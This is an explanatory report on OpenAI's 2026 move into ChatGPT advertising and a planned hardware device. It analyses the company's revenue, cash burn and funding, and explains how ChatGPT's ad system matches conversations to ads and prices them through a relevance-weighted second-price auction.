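# OpenAI's 2026 "practical adoption" plan: advertising in ChatGPT and a first hardware device

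## What OpenAI announced in January 2026

OpenAI is the American artificial-intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot it launched in late 2022. By January 2026 about 800 million people used ChatGPT at least once a week, and about 95% of its users paid nothing. The company's revenue came from subscribers and from businesses and software developers who paid to use its models. Within six days that month, its executives said that they would start testing advertising in ChatGPT, that the focus for the year was "practical adoption", and that a first hardware device was on its way.

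Three OpenAI executives made these statements on separate occasions. Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, announced the ads on Friday 16 January. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, published an essay about practical adoption on Sunday the 18th. Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, talked about the device on Monday the 19th at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Friar defended the ads onstage there on Wednesday the 21st. The ads and hardware came to be seen as one plan because of the timing of the statements and the press coverage. Neither Simo's announcement nor Friar's essay mentioned a device.

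### Ads on the Free and Go plans

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, to the United States at $8 a month. Go had started in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, which Willison (2026), in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, converts to around $4.40, and had since spread to 170 more countries. In the same announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo wrote that the company would begin testing ads "in the coming weeks" for logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. A labelled ad would appear below ChatGPT's answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. She also listed principles, chief among them a promise that ads would not influence the answers.

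The plans as they stood that day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026):

| Plan | US price per month | What it offered | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited messages, uploads and images | Test planned |
| Go | $8 | Ten times the free limits, longer memory, the GPT-5.2 Instant model | Test planned |
| Plus | $20 | The GPT-5.2 Thinking model for harder problems, the coding agent Codex | None |
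| Pro | $200 | The GPT-5.2 Pro model, the most memory, early previews of features | None |
| Business, Enterprise | Separate workplace pricing | Accounts for organizations | None |

Go customers, then, would pay and see ads as well. The cheapest plan without them cost $20.

Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026), a third-party price tracker, still listed Go at $8 and Plus at $20 in September. OpenAI has changed its Pro pricing, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists Pro at $100, $200 and $500. A standard Business seat costs $20 a month billed annually or $25 billed monthly, and OpenAI also sells a premium seat at $100 or $125.

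### Altman's "last resort"

Much of the January coverage quoted an earlier remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he hated ads. He made it at Harvard on 1 May 2024, in a public interview with Patrick Chung of the venture-capital firm Xfund in front of more than a thousand students. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) wrongly dates the remark to October 2024. The May date appears in Harvard Magazine's report from the time, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard*, and in Start Here's listing of the recording, *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*.

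Altman gave two reasons that evening for disliking ads. He had what he called a personal bias against them as a matter of taste, and he thought they made the company's interests diverge from the user's, though he granted that they had given the early internet a business model. He found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". SmarterX's *Sam Altman Said He 'Hates Ads.' Now They're Coming to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us." According to Tubefilter, he preferred that rich people keep paying so that others could use ChatGPT free.

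Altman explained the turn to what had been a last resort in a post on X on 16 January, which the trade publication afaqs quoted. He wrote that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay", and that he was hopeful a business model like this one could work. That explains why the 2024 arrangement fell short. According to internal figures that The Information obtained and SmarterX repeated, only about 5% of weekly users were paying for Plus or Pro in July 2025, a small group to support everyone else. This explanation does not affect the 2024 argument about incentives. Altman responded to that argument in the same post by promising that OpenAI would not take money to influence an answer.

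### Friar's essay

Friar published *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) two days after the ads announcement. Her phrase "practical adoption" appears only near the end, after a long argument about how OpenAI makes money.

Friar starts from the rule that what OpenAI charges should rise with the value customers get. Consumer subscriptions came first, then workplace subscriptions and usage-based pricing, then the API (through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models). She writes that advertising "follows the same arc", arguing that people close to a purchase can benefit from seeing relevant options if these are clearly labeled and useful. Friar treats ads as an ordinary part of the business, not an experiment. She even lists "a free ad- and commerce-supported tier" among the things OpenAI operates "today", although Simo had written two days earlier that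 the ads were not launching yet.

The centre of the essay is a loop, which Friar calls a flywheel. It runs like this:

1. OpenAI buys compute, the computing capacity that it needs to train and run its models.
2. More compute lets its researchers build more capable models.
3. Better models make better products.
4. Better products bring in more users, who use them for more things.
5. Use brings revenue, and the revenue pays for the next round of compute.

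As evidence, she compares OpenAI's compute with its annualized revenue. Compute, which OpenAI measures in gigawatts of electrical power, grew from 0.2 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion over the same years.

Annualized revenue (Friar writes "ARR") is revenue at the current pace, scaled up to a full year. For a business growing this fast, the year-end figure is much higher than the year's actual revenue. If OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown at a constant rate from $6 billion at the start of 2025 to $20 billion at the end, its actual revenue for the year would have been roughly $12 billion. Friar said in Davos that she prefers the annualized figure because it shows the current load on the business, and therefore how much compute she has to find.

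OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute in each of the three years. Friar concludes from this that a lack of compute held OpenAI back, and that more of it would have brought customers and revenue faster. She may be right, but three data points that rise together can't establish it. Fast-growing revenue also makes it easier for a company to raise money and rent machines, which would produce the same ratio.

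The link from revenue back to compute is weak, because OpenAI has so far not been paying for its machines out of sales alone. On the Davos panel, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026), Friar listed the other sources: a $41 billion sale of shares in 2025, a deal that could give OpenAI almost 11% of the chipmaker AMD if it buys enough AMD chips, and a partnership still under discussion in which Nvidia would help to fund purchases of its own chips. *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'* (Peters, 2026), The Verge's article on Friar's essay, puts OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion, compared with the $20 billion in revenue.

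Friar's scheme also works less well at the previous step when users are on the free plan. These users consume compute but pay nothing, so growth in free use raises costs without raising revenue. The role of ads in the scheme is to earn some revenue from that use.

### What "practical adoption" refers to

Friar defines the focus for 2026 as closing the gap between what AI can already do and what people, companies and countries do with it day to day. OpenAI calls this gap the "capability overhang". Friar writes that the opportunity is largest "in health, science, and enterprise". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, summarizes the company's research on the gap, which found that across more than 70 countries, some use ChatGPT's advanced features three times as much per person as others, and that income alone does not explain the difference. Pakistan and Vietnam are among the heaviest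 users of OpenAI's agentic tools, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

Friar also often says that the most advanced users consume seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user, by which she means tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Lehane told Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) that people and companies who use AI well were seeing a seven-times multiplier in economic productivity. This appears to be the same figure. If so, he presented a measure of use as a measure of output, though someone who puts seven times as many tokens through ChatGPT has not necessarily done seven times as much work.

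Advertising fits these priorities loosely. Simo's rules for the test kept ads out of conversations about health, and the workplace plans carry no ads, so ads can earn almost nothing directly in two of the three fields Friar picked out. In the third, science, she expects revenue from licences or from prices that depend on results. Her example in Davos was a customer discovering a drug with OpenAI's help and paying OpenAI with a licence to it.

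Friar does not mention the consumer device in the essay. She uses the word "hardware" twice, both times for data-centre equipment. Peters suggested that "perhaps" some of the practical adoption might come in the form of OpenAI's devices. Quartz covered Lehane's remarks and Friar's essay in one article, linking them with the word "separately", and the evidence does not seem to support a closer connection.

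### What Lehane said about the device

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, the hardware company of former Apple designer Jony Ive, and in a promotional video at the time it looked forward to "sharing our work with you next year". Lehane gave an update on stage in Davos, telling Ina Fried of Axios that OpenAI was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* was the first report of his remarks. He listed "devices" among the big things coming from the company that year and expected to have news "much later in the year", but he would not say whether the first device was a pin, an earpiece or something else. He called the latter part of 2026 the "most likely" timing but added that "we will see how things advance", and he did not commit to putting the device on sale in 2026.

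Within days, several reports had confused the device's unveiling with its release, which can come many months later. Quartz took "most likely" to refer to a release date. At TechCrunch, Mehta (2026) correctly wrote "announce" in the text, but the headline was *OpenAI aims to ship its first device in 2026*. Four days after its first report, Axios made the same mistake in *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming* (2026), writing that Lehane had said the device was "scheduled to be released" in the second half of the year.

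A few weeks later, OpenAI clarified the timing in a court filing in a trademark dispute over the name "io". The company stated that its first device would not ship before the end of February 2027, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware*. This contradicts the January headlines that used the word "release", but is consistent with what Lehane said. By July, Fortune (2026) was again using the word "unveil" and noted that the device still had no release date.

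### The argument over ads in Davos

OpenAI's rivals received the ads worse than the device. On Tuesday 20 January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called it interesting that OpenAI had "gone for that so early" and added that maybe it felt it needed more revenue. Two days before Simo's announcement, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman (2026), *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on Wednesday that his company did not need to "monetize a billion free users". Alex Heath reported both men's comments in *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, published in the newsletter Sources.

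Friar got the question on her panel that same Wednesday. "Early is a weird word," she said, because an advertising business only works at scale, and ChatGPT, with 800 million weekly users, was already far larger than many companies had been when they started selling ads. She said that some 95% of users were on the free plan, and that OpenAI's mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) for humanity at large, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Giving all those people access, she said, required a strong business model.

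Friar also gave an example. A user who is expecting a baby asks ChatGPT for the best strollers at a certain price. ChatGPT, which already remembers a good deal about the user, suggests some options. When the user asks for help completing the purchase, Friar said, a conversation with an advertiser can begin.

Lehane answered the rivals more bluntly over breakfast with Heath on Thursday. "You do have to pay for compute," he said, and he called Amodei's position elitist. Heath thought the talk of democratic access was "a nice bit of spin" on a financially motivated decision, though neither Friar nor Lehane denied Hassabis's guess that OpenAI needed the revenue.

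## How OpenAI earns and spends its money

Figures covering most of a year have come out since Hassabis guessed that OpenAI needed the revenue from ads. OpenAI is privately held and does not publish full accounts, so nearly all of these figures come from investor documents and unnamed people who spoke to newspapers. OpenAI has announced its user numbers and a few growth rates. It expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and expects to spend about $45 billion more in cash than it takes in.

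### The four sources of revenue

OpenAI sells consumer and workplace subscriptions, API access to its models for developers, and ads. Heavier use affects these sources of revenue differently. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month regardless of how much they use ChatGPT. Heavier use raises OpenAI's costs without adding revenue unless the subscriber moves to a more expensive plan, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. API customers pay for what they use, so their bills rise with OpenAI's costs. Workplace plans combine a price per seat with some usage-based charges. Ads bring in money from people who use ChatGPT for free or pay $8 a month.

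OpenAI has not said exactly how its revenue splits between business customers and consumers. Greg Brockman, its president, said at a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November that most of it now comes from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Because he contrasted business customers with consumers, the business share presumably includes the API as well as the workplace plans.

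OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, and more than half of that, or roughly $25 billion, comes from business customers. Ads had reached an annualized $3 billion by early December, about 6% of the total. If OpenAI counts ads as consumer revenue, consumer subscriptions bring in less than roughly $22 billion, or 44%.

The share of revenue from businesses has grown quickly. OpenAI says its annualized revenue from enterprise customers doubled in the third quarter. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that Bloomberg's reporters attributed the company's recovery that quarter to its latest models, steep price cuts and more emphasis on AI agents. Anthropic still earned more in the quarter, $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, but it counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

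### Annualized revenue and money earned

OpenAI's full-year revenue for 2025 was roughly $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026), although its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of the year.

The 2026 quarters show the same gap:

| Period | Revenue earned | Quarter's revenue times four | Annualized revenue reported |
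|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | About $13 billion | n/a | Over $20 billion at year end |
| First quarter 2026 | About $5.7 billion | $23 billion | n/a |
| Second quarter 2026 | $6.7 billion | $27 billion | n/a |
| Third quarter 2026 | $10 billion | $40 billion | About $50 billion at the end of September |
| Fourth quarter 2026 (forecast) | Nearly $13 billion | Nearly $52 billion | About $50 billion at the end of November |

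The first-quarter figure follows from Dina's report that revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion. The fourth-quarter forecast comes from *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The four quarters total about $35 billion, which matches OpenAI's forecast for the year.

The third-quarter figure of $10 billion is consistent with the annual pace of $50 billion that OpenAI gave investors. If the pace rose steadily from about $30 billion a year in early July to $50 billion at the end of September, it averaged $40 billion, which is $10 billion over three months.

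OpenAI calculates its revenue by adding its income from active subscriptions to a projection of what customers will spend on usage over a year, based on recent data, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Fortune reporter Forlini (2026), who notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies sometimes scale up a single day's revenue to a full year. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI reached its $3 billion advertising figure this way, using revenue from Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the American year.

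Some of the confusion over OpenAI's revenue comes from mixing up dates. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes the $50 billion that OpenAI reported in October as $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month before. According to 虎嗅网, $70 billion was the annualized revenue that OpenAI expected to reach by the end of December. If that is correct, the $20 billion difference was growth that OpenAI still expected.

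### Whether compute drives revenue

Friar concluded from the matching growth of compute and revenue up to 2025 that more compute would have brought in more revenue. But revenue growth may have led to more compute, or better models may have raised both by attracting customers and convincing financiers that more customers would follow. OpenAI also buys compute years ahead based on its own revenue forecasts, so if those forecasts are roughly right, compute and revenue will rise together whatever the cause.

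Telling these explanations apart requires a period when compute and revenue moved separately. Friar writes in her essay that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, and the second half of 2026 may be one such period. OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply, yet its annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as at the end of September. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed the stall to customers who had not increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected, and did not blame a shortage of compute. The price cuts in the third quarter also suggest that compute was not the constraint, because a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to cut prices.

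This is an imperfect test because OpenAI has not released a gigawatt figure for 2026 to compare with the earlier ones, and some of the spending may be for machines that are not running yet. Still, it suggests a narrower claim than Friar's. A shortage of compute can hold revenue back, and may well have done so up to 2025, but extra compute does not bring in customers who prefer a rival's model.

### Missed targets

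OpenAI missed its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and then missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Decoder adds that OpenAI missed its first-quarter revenue target and that the rate of subscriber cancellations had raised concerns. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed competition from Google's Gemini chatbot, and from Anthropic in coding and business sales.

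The same reports said Friar had worried internally that OpenAI might be unable to pay for its future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly, and that the board had questioned Altman's strategy of committing to ever more capacity. Altman and Friar dismissed the reports of disagreement in a joint statement. In November, Brockman acknowledged that the first half of the year had been quite hard for the business, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026).

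OpenAI later recovered much of this ground. After the strong third quarter, it told investors to expect $35 billion in revenue for 2026, above its earlier target of $30 billion. ChatGPT has also passed a billion weekly users, though late. OpenAI reported more than 900 million in February and 1.2 billion on 2 December.

Growth then stopped again. Annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast, which implies a forecast of around $62 billion. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the Wall Street Journal's article, attributes the 20% figure to only one of the Journal's sources, but the figure fits with the earlier hope of $70 billion by the end of December.

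The Journal's sources blamed the stall on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. That can explain only part of it, since revenue had already been flat for almost seven weeks when OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Competition fits the dates better. 虎嗅网 notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 19 days after OpenAI's well-received GPT-6 Astra, and that Google launched a Gemini 4 model on 13 October at a fifth of Astra's API price.

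OpenAI's spokesman told the Journal that the company was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, that its ad business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. OpenAI also cited its third-quarter enterprise growth in its reply to Fortune. It did not dispute the $50 billion or the two flat months in either reply.

If OpenAI's revenue stays flat at an annualized $50 billion, its total for 2026 will hardly change. It would earn $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, close to its forecast. But its 2027 forecast of about $105 billion would be harder to meet. Starting that year at an annualized $50 billion and growing at a constant rate, revenue would have to reach an annualized rate of about $190 billion by the end of the year. From a start of $70 billion, it would have had to reach only about $150 billion.

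### One hundred million paying users

On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. In February it had reported more than 50 million. The number has not necessarily doubled, because the February count covered only consumer plans and the December count includes business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are individuals.

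About one in twelve weekly users now pays, compared with the one in twenty that Friar gave in Davos, though the change of definition may also affect this comparison. No one can work out revenue from the number of paying users without knowing how many are on each plan, because a year of Go costs $96 in the US and a year of Plus costs $240.

Brockman has since played down user numbers himself. In an internal memo, he made "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's main goal ahead of its stock market listing, Constantin (2026) reported on 4 December in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. This measure counts a dollar expected in a few years as worth less than a dollar expected soon. 虎嗅网 explains that, in practice, employees should prioritize work that will raise revenue quickly.

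### Losses and cash burn

OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter has been reported as both $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The smaller figure is an "adjusted" loss, which leaves out the shares that OpenAI gives its employees as pay. Those shares account for the $2.6 billion difference, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

The adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but revenue grew faster. OpenAI lost about $1.51 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third.

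Cash burn differs from expenses. Pay in shares is an expense that uses no cash, while paying in advance for computing capacity uses cash before it appears as an expense. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and forecast in February that it would burn $25 billion in 2026. It now expects to burn $45 billion, 80% more, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion for the other three.

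Over the same months, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast by $5 billion. If cash income rose by about as much, its spending must be about $25 billion above the February plan. 杨 names computing contracts and hardware development as the main causes. The hardware includes a custom AI chip called Jalapeño and the consumer device, but the reports do not include the device's share.

OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). With $105 billion of revenue, it would spend around $145 billion that year.

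### Cash, commitments and new funding

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, so it is not about to run out of money. The Information reported the same balance less precisely, as "more than $100 billion." Much of this cash presumably comes from the $122 billion that OpenAI raised earlier in the year, although investors attached conditions to parts of that sum.

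Even on the pessimistic assumption that all $41 billion of the burn after March fell in the last three months of the year, which it certainly did not, OpenAI would enter 2027 with about $89 billion. If it burned another $40 billion in 2027 and raised nothing new, it would end that year with $49 billion. The revenue forecast is the weakest part of this calculation. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027 and have $14 billion left.

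OpenAI's cash is small compared with its longer-term commitments. The company has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing capacity by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that is $150 billion a year, more than four times this year's revenue. The figure was $1.4 trillion in January and about $600 billion in April, but these totals probably cover different contracts and periods, so they don't show that the commitments fell and then rose.

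It is also unclear how firm the commitments are. Friar wrote in January that OpenAI builds flexibility into its contracts and commits capital in stages as demand appears. Even so, a company presentation from July projected a total cash shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, about twice the cash OpenAI held in September.

So OpenAI has to keep raising money, and this has become harder. In September it was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Demand fell short, and OpenAI reduced the target to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors had committed about $11 billion by early November, and OpenAI has given the others more time (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, citing the Financial Times). Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue are leading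 the round (HedgeCo.Net, 2026, *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*). One adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest. The full $20 billion would cover less than half of the cash OpenAI is burning this year.

OpenAI plans to borrow, but without a credit rating from the major agencies it has to pay high interest. The remaining large source of money is a stock market listing. Altman had wanted to list early, while Friar thought that OpenAI would not be ready in 2026 to meet the legal reporting requirements for public companies. The timetable has since shifted toward Friar's position. Brockman said in November that OpenAI would be ready in 2027, and the Financial Times reports that it is aiming for the first half of that year. Two investors told the newspaper that unless the mood about AI improves soon, OpenAI might have to list at a valuation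 below $1.25 trillion.

### Financial need or free access

OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access, while its rivals suggested that it needed the money. These explanations overlap, since some of the spending OpenAI needs to cover goes to free users. But ChatGPT had been free for more than three years without ads, so a wish to keep it free can't by itself explain why OpenAI announced ads in January 2026.

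Financial pressure explains the date better. OpenAI had just missed its goal of a billion weekly users, and it was about to forecast that it would burn three times as much cash as in 2025. It had enormous computing contracts to pay for, and about 95% of its users brought in no revenue.

OpenAI needed a convincing source of future income, though, more than it needed the cash itself. It still raised $122 billion within months of announcing the ads, far more than any early ad business could have brought in. At an Axios event on 3 December, Friar said that investors' second-largest concern, after trust, was how OpenAI would make money from its huge consumer audience. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), citing the Financial Times, instead ranks the valuation as the top concern and OpenAI's ability to raise cash as the second. A fast-growing ad business helps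 with all of these except trust.

Ads still directly cover only a small share of OpenAI's costs. The annualized $3 billion in ad revenue equals 6.7% of this year's expected cash burn. At the $2 billion that OpenAI reported less than a month earlier, the share is 4.4%. Both percentages overstate the ads' contribution, because they compare a full year of revenue at the latest pace with the burn in a year when ads earned far less than that. They also leave out the cost of running the ad business.

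The argument that ads fund free access has a similar problem of scale. About 1.1 billion weekly users don't pay, so even if none of the $3 billion came from Go subscribers, it would be only about $2.70 a year per free user. OpenAI has not disclosed what a free user costs to serve. If the cost is higher than $2.70 a year, subscribers, business customers and investors are still paying the rest.

OpenAI could strengthen its case by using growing ad revenue to give free users better models or higher limits. On 3 December, however, Friar said that OpenAI earns revenue to develop AI further. In his memo, Brockman also puts near-term revenue ahead of user numbers until the listing.

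## How ChatGPT chooses, shows and prices an ad

After a user sends ChatGPT a message, OpenAI's software checks whether the conversation can carry an ad, searches for ads that suit it and runs an auction among them. OpenAI often charges the advertiser a few dollars when the user clicks its link. Friar's stroller example from Davos illustrates these steps. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is expecting a baby, mentions that she lives on the third floor of a building with no elevator, and a few messages later asks which strollers cost less than $400.

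### Who sees ads

A user can see an ad only if she is a logged-in adult on the Free or Go plan. Simo set these limits in January, and OpenAI kept them when the American test began on 9 February (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, mentions age prediction "where available", so for some accounts the exclusion may depend entirely on the age the user gave.

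She also has to live in a country where OpenAI runs ads. OpenAI started in the United States, then added Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By late October it ran ads in 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

### Conversations and products that OpenAI excludes

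OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, protects advertisers by barring ads from conversations about weapons, gambling, political campaigning, wars and disasters, contentious social issues, sexual content and about a dozen other subjects. To protect users, it also bars ads when someone discloses grief, loneliness, serious money or legal trouble, a sensitive health condition or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

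Whether an ad can appear depends on how central the subject is to the conversation and whether the user reveals something personal and sensitive. An ad can still be allowed after a passing mention, but a fictional or educational framing does not automatically make one acceptable. The stroller conversation should qualify for an ad, but it should stop qualifying if the woman goes on to say that she is grieving for an earlier pregnancy.

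OpenAI has narrowed its rule on ads near health topics. In February, it said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The November policy covers a sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and significant mental distress in a specific person. This wording seems to allow ads near general questions about diet or sleep, though OpenAI says its examples are not exhaustive. The company now also accepts ads from approved American hospitals, dentists and health insurers, and such questions would be an obvious place for them.

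OpenAI has separate rules for what an ad may promote:

| OpenAI's treatment | Products and services |
|---|---|
| Accepts | Household and consumer goods, local services, travel, entertainment, digital products, education |
| Accepts in the US from approved or licensed advertisers | Health insurance, hospitals, dental and vision care, credit cards, mortgages, personal loans, legal services |
| Refuses | Alcohol, tobacco, cannabis, gambling, dating apps, political and government ads, listings for individual jobs or homes, debt settlement |

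A casino can still advertise its hotel rooms if gambling is not the focus, and a jobs website can advertise itself but not a particular vacancy. Before an ad can run, OpenAI's software reviews the advertiser, the ad and the web page it links to. The software passes some of the riskier or less certain cases to human reviewers.

### The data used for matching, and what users can switch off

OpenAI always uses the current conversation to match ads. In February it also listed the user's past chats and interactions with ads as possible inputs. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, says that using this wider context depends on the country and the user's settings. The settings also cover memory, the facts about a user that ChatGPT keeps between chats. From the current conversation alone, the system could use the woman's lack of an elevator and her $400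 limit. With personalization on, it could also use a chat from last month about hiking, or her click on an ad for baby clothes.

By August OpenAI let advertisers narrow their audience by location, platform and "custom audiences". In online advertising, that last term usually means lists of existing customers or past website visitors that the advertiser supplies. In February OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting. A minimum list size would be one such guardrail, but the August announcement does not mention any.

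Users can dismiss an ad, see why they got it, view their ad history, and delete their ad data. They can also switch off personalization, or stop the system from using past chats and memory. Switching off personalization changes which ads appear but does not remove them, because the system can still match ads to the current conversation.

People on the Free plan can opt out of ads altogether in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI described no such option for Go, so Go customers have to upgrade to Plus to avoid ads.

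### From a conversation to a list of candidates

OpenAI explained its ad selection system on 21 October 2026 in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, a post in the *Engineering* section of its newsroom. EconoTimes described the steps the next day.

The system writes its own search queries from the conversation. For example, it might combine the woman's messages into "light folding stroller for stairs under $400", a query she never typed. It also turns the conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An index then finds ads whose embeddings are close to those of the conversation. This search is approximate, so it can miss a good match, but it is much faster than comparing the conversation with every ad.

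A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job then interprets the chat and selects candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes it as a custom "orchestrator" that works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation. The earlier turns matter in the stroller example because the woman's latest message contains only a product and a price, and the detail that makes weight and folding important came a few messages before.

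Osmundson also says the orchestrator runs the auction, whereas EconoTimes reports that a separate auction tool sets the placement and price. Both descriptions fit a design in which the model calls the auction as a tool. The auction's rules would then determine the price, and the model would have no discretion over it.

Candidate ads must also pass checks for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters enforce the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, remove duplicates, and keep each campaign within its budget and on its spending schedule. Finally, the system can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

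Advertisers influence the matching only indirectly. They can write "context hints" that describe the conversations, topics or keywords that interest them, but OpenAI does not treat these as exact keywords or guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. The system also uses the ad's title, text and landing page. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* recommends explaining what a product does for people, whom it suits and when it helps. A stroller ad that mentions stairs would probably do better here than one with a general slogan.

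The ad system's services, models and code are separate from those that write ChatGPT's answers. If the ad system is slow or fails, the user still gets the answer on time, without an ad. The separation also makes it easier for OpenAI to keep its promise of answer independence, because the model that writes the answer doesn't need information about the ad that will appear below it. However, this description of the design comes from OpenAI and is not a test of whether the company keeps that promise.

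### The auction

OpenAI chooses among the eligible ads with what it calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Each advertiser sets a maximum bid, and the system ranks the ads by bid and relevance combined. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes the simplest version of such an auction, in which the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score between 0 and 1.

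| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance score | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department store, general baby sale | $5.00 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| Marketplace for used baby goods | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Maker of a light folding stroller | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 |

The stroller maker wins with the lowest bid. Its price per click is the runner-up's total divided by its own relevance score:

2.00 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50

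The department store bid the most but came last. With its relevance score of 0.3, it would have to bid more than $8 to win. It might pay less with a more relevant ad. If an ad for one suitable stroller raised the store's score to 0.5, its $5 bid would give it a total of 2.50, enough to win at $4.80 per click.

Weighting bids by relevance can also raise OpenAI's revenue. Suppose the relevance scores reflect how often people click, and a thousand views bring the department store 3 clicks, the marketplace 5 and the stroller maker 8. The stroller maker then pays $2.50 per click, or $20 per thousand views. If OpenAI ranked the ads by bid alone, the department store would win and pay the marketplace's bid of $4 per click, or $12 per thousand views.

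In February, OpenAI told users that if several advertisers were available, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. It did not mention bids. That description may have been accurate while OpenAI was selling ads to a small group at agreed prices, but a relevance-weighted auction does not always put the most relevant ad first. If the marketplace had bid $5 in the example, its ad would have scored 2.50 and beaten the more relevant stroller ad.

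OpenAI has not published its actual formula for choosing ads. It has not said how it calculates relevance, how it weighs relevance against the bid, or how it compares pay-per-view bids with pay-per-click bids. According to its guide, the system selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes" and aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users. The formula could therefore include the chance that the user buys something or dismisses the ad.

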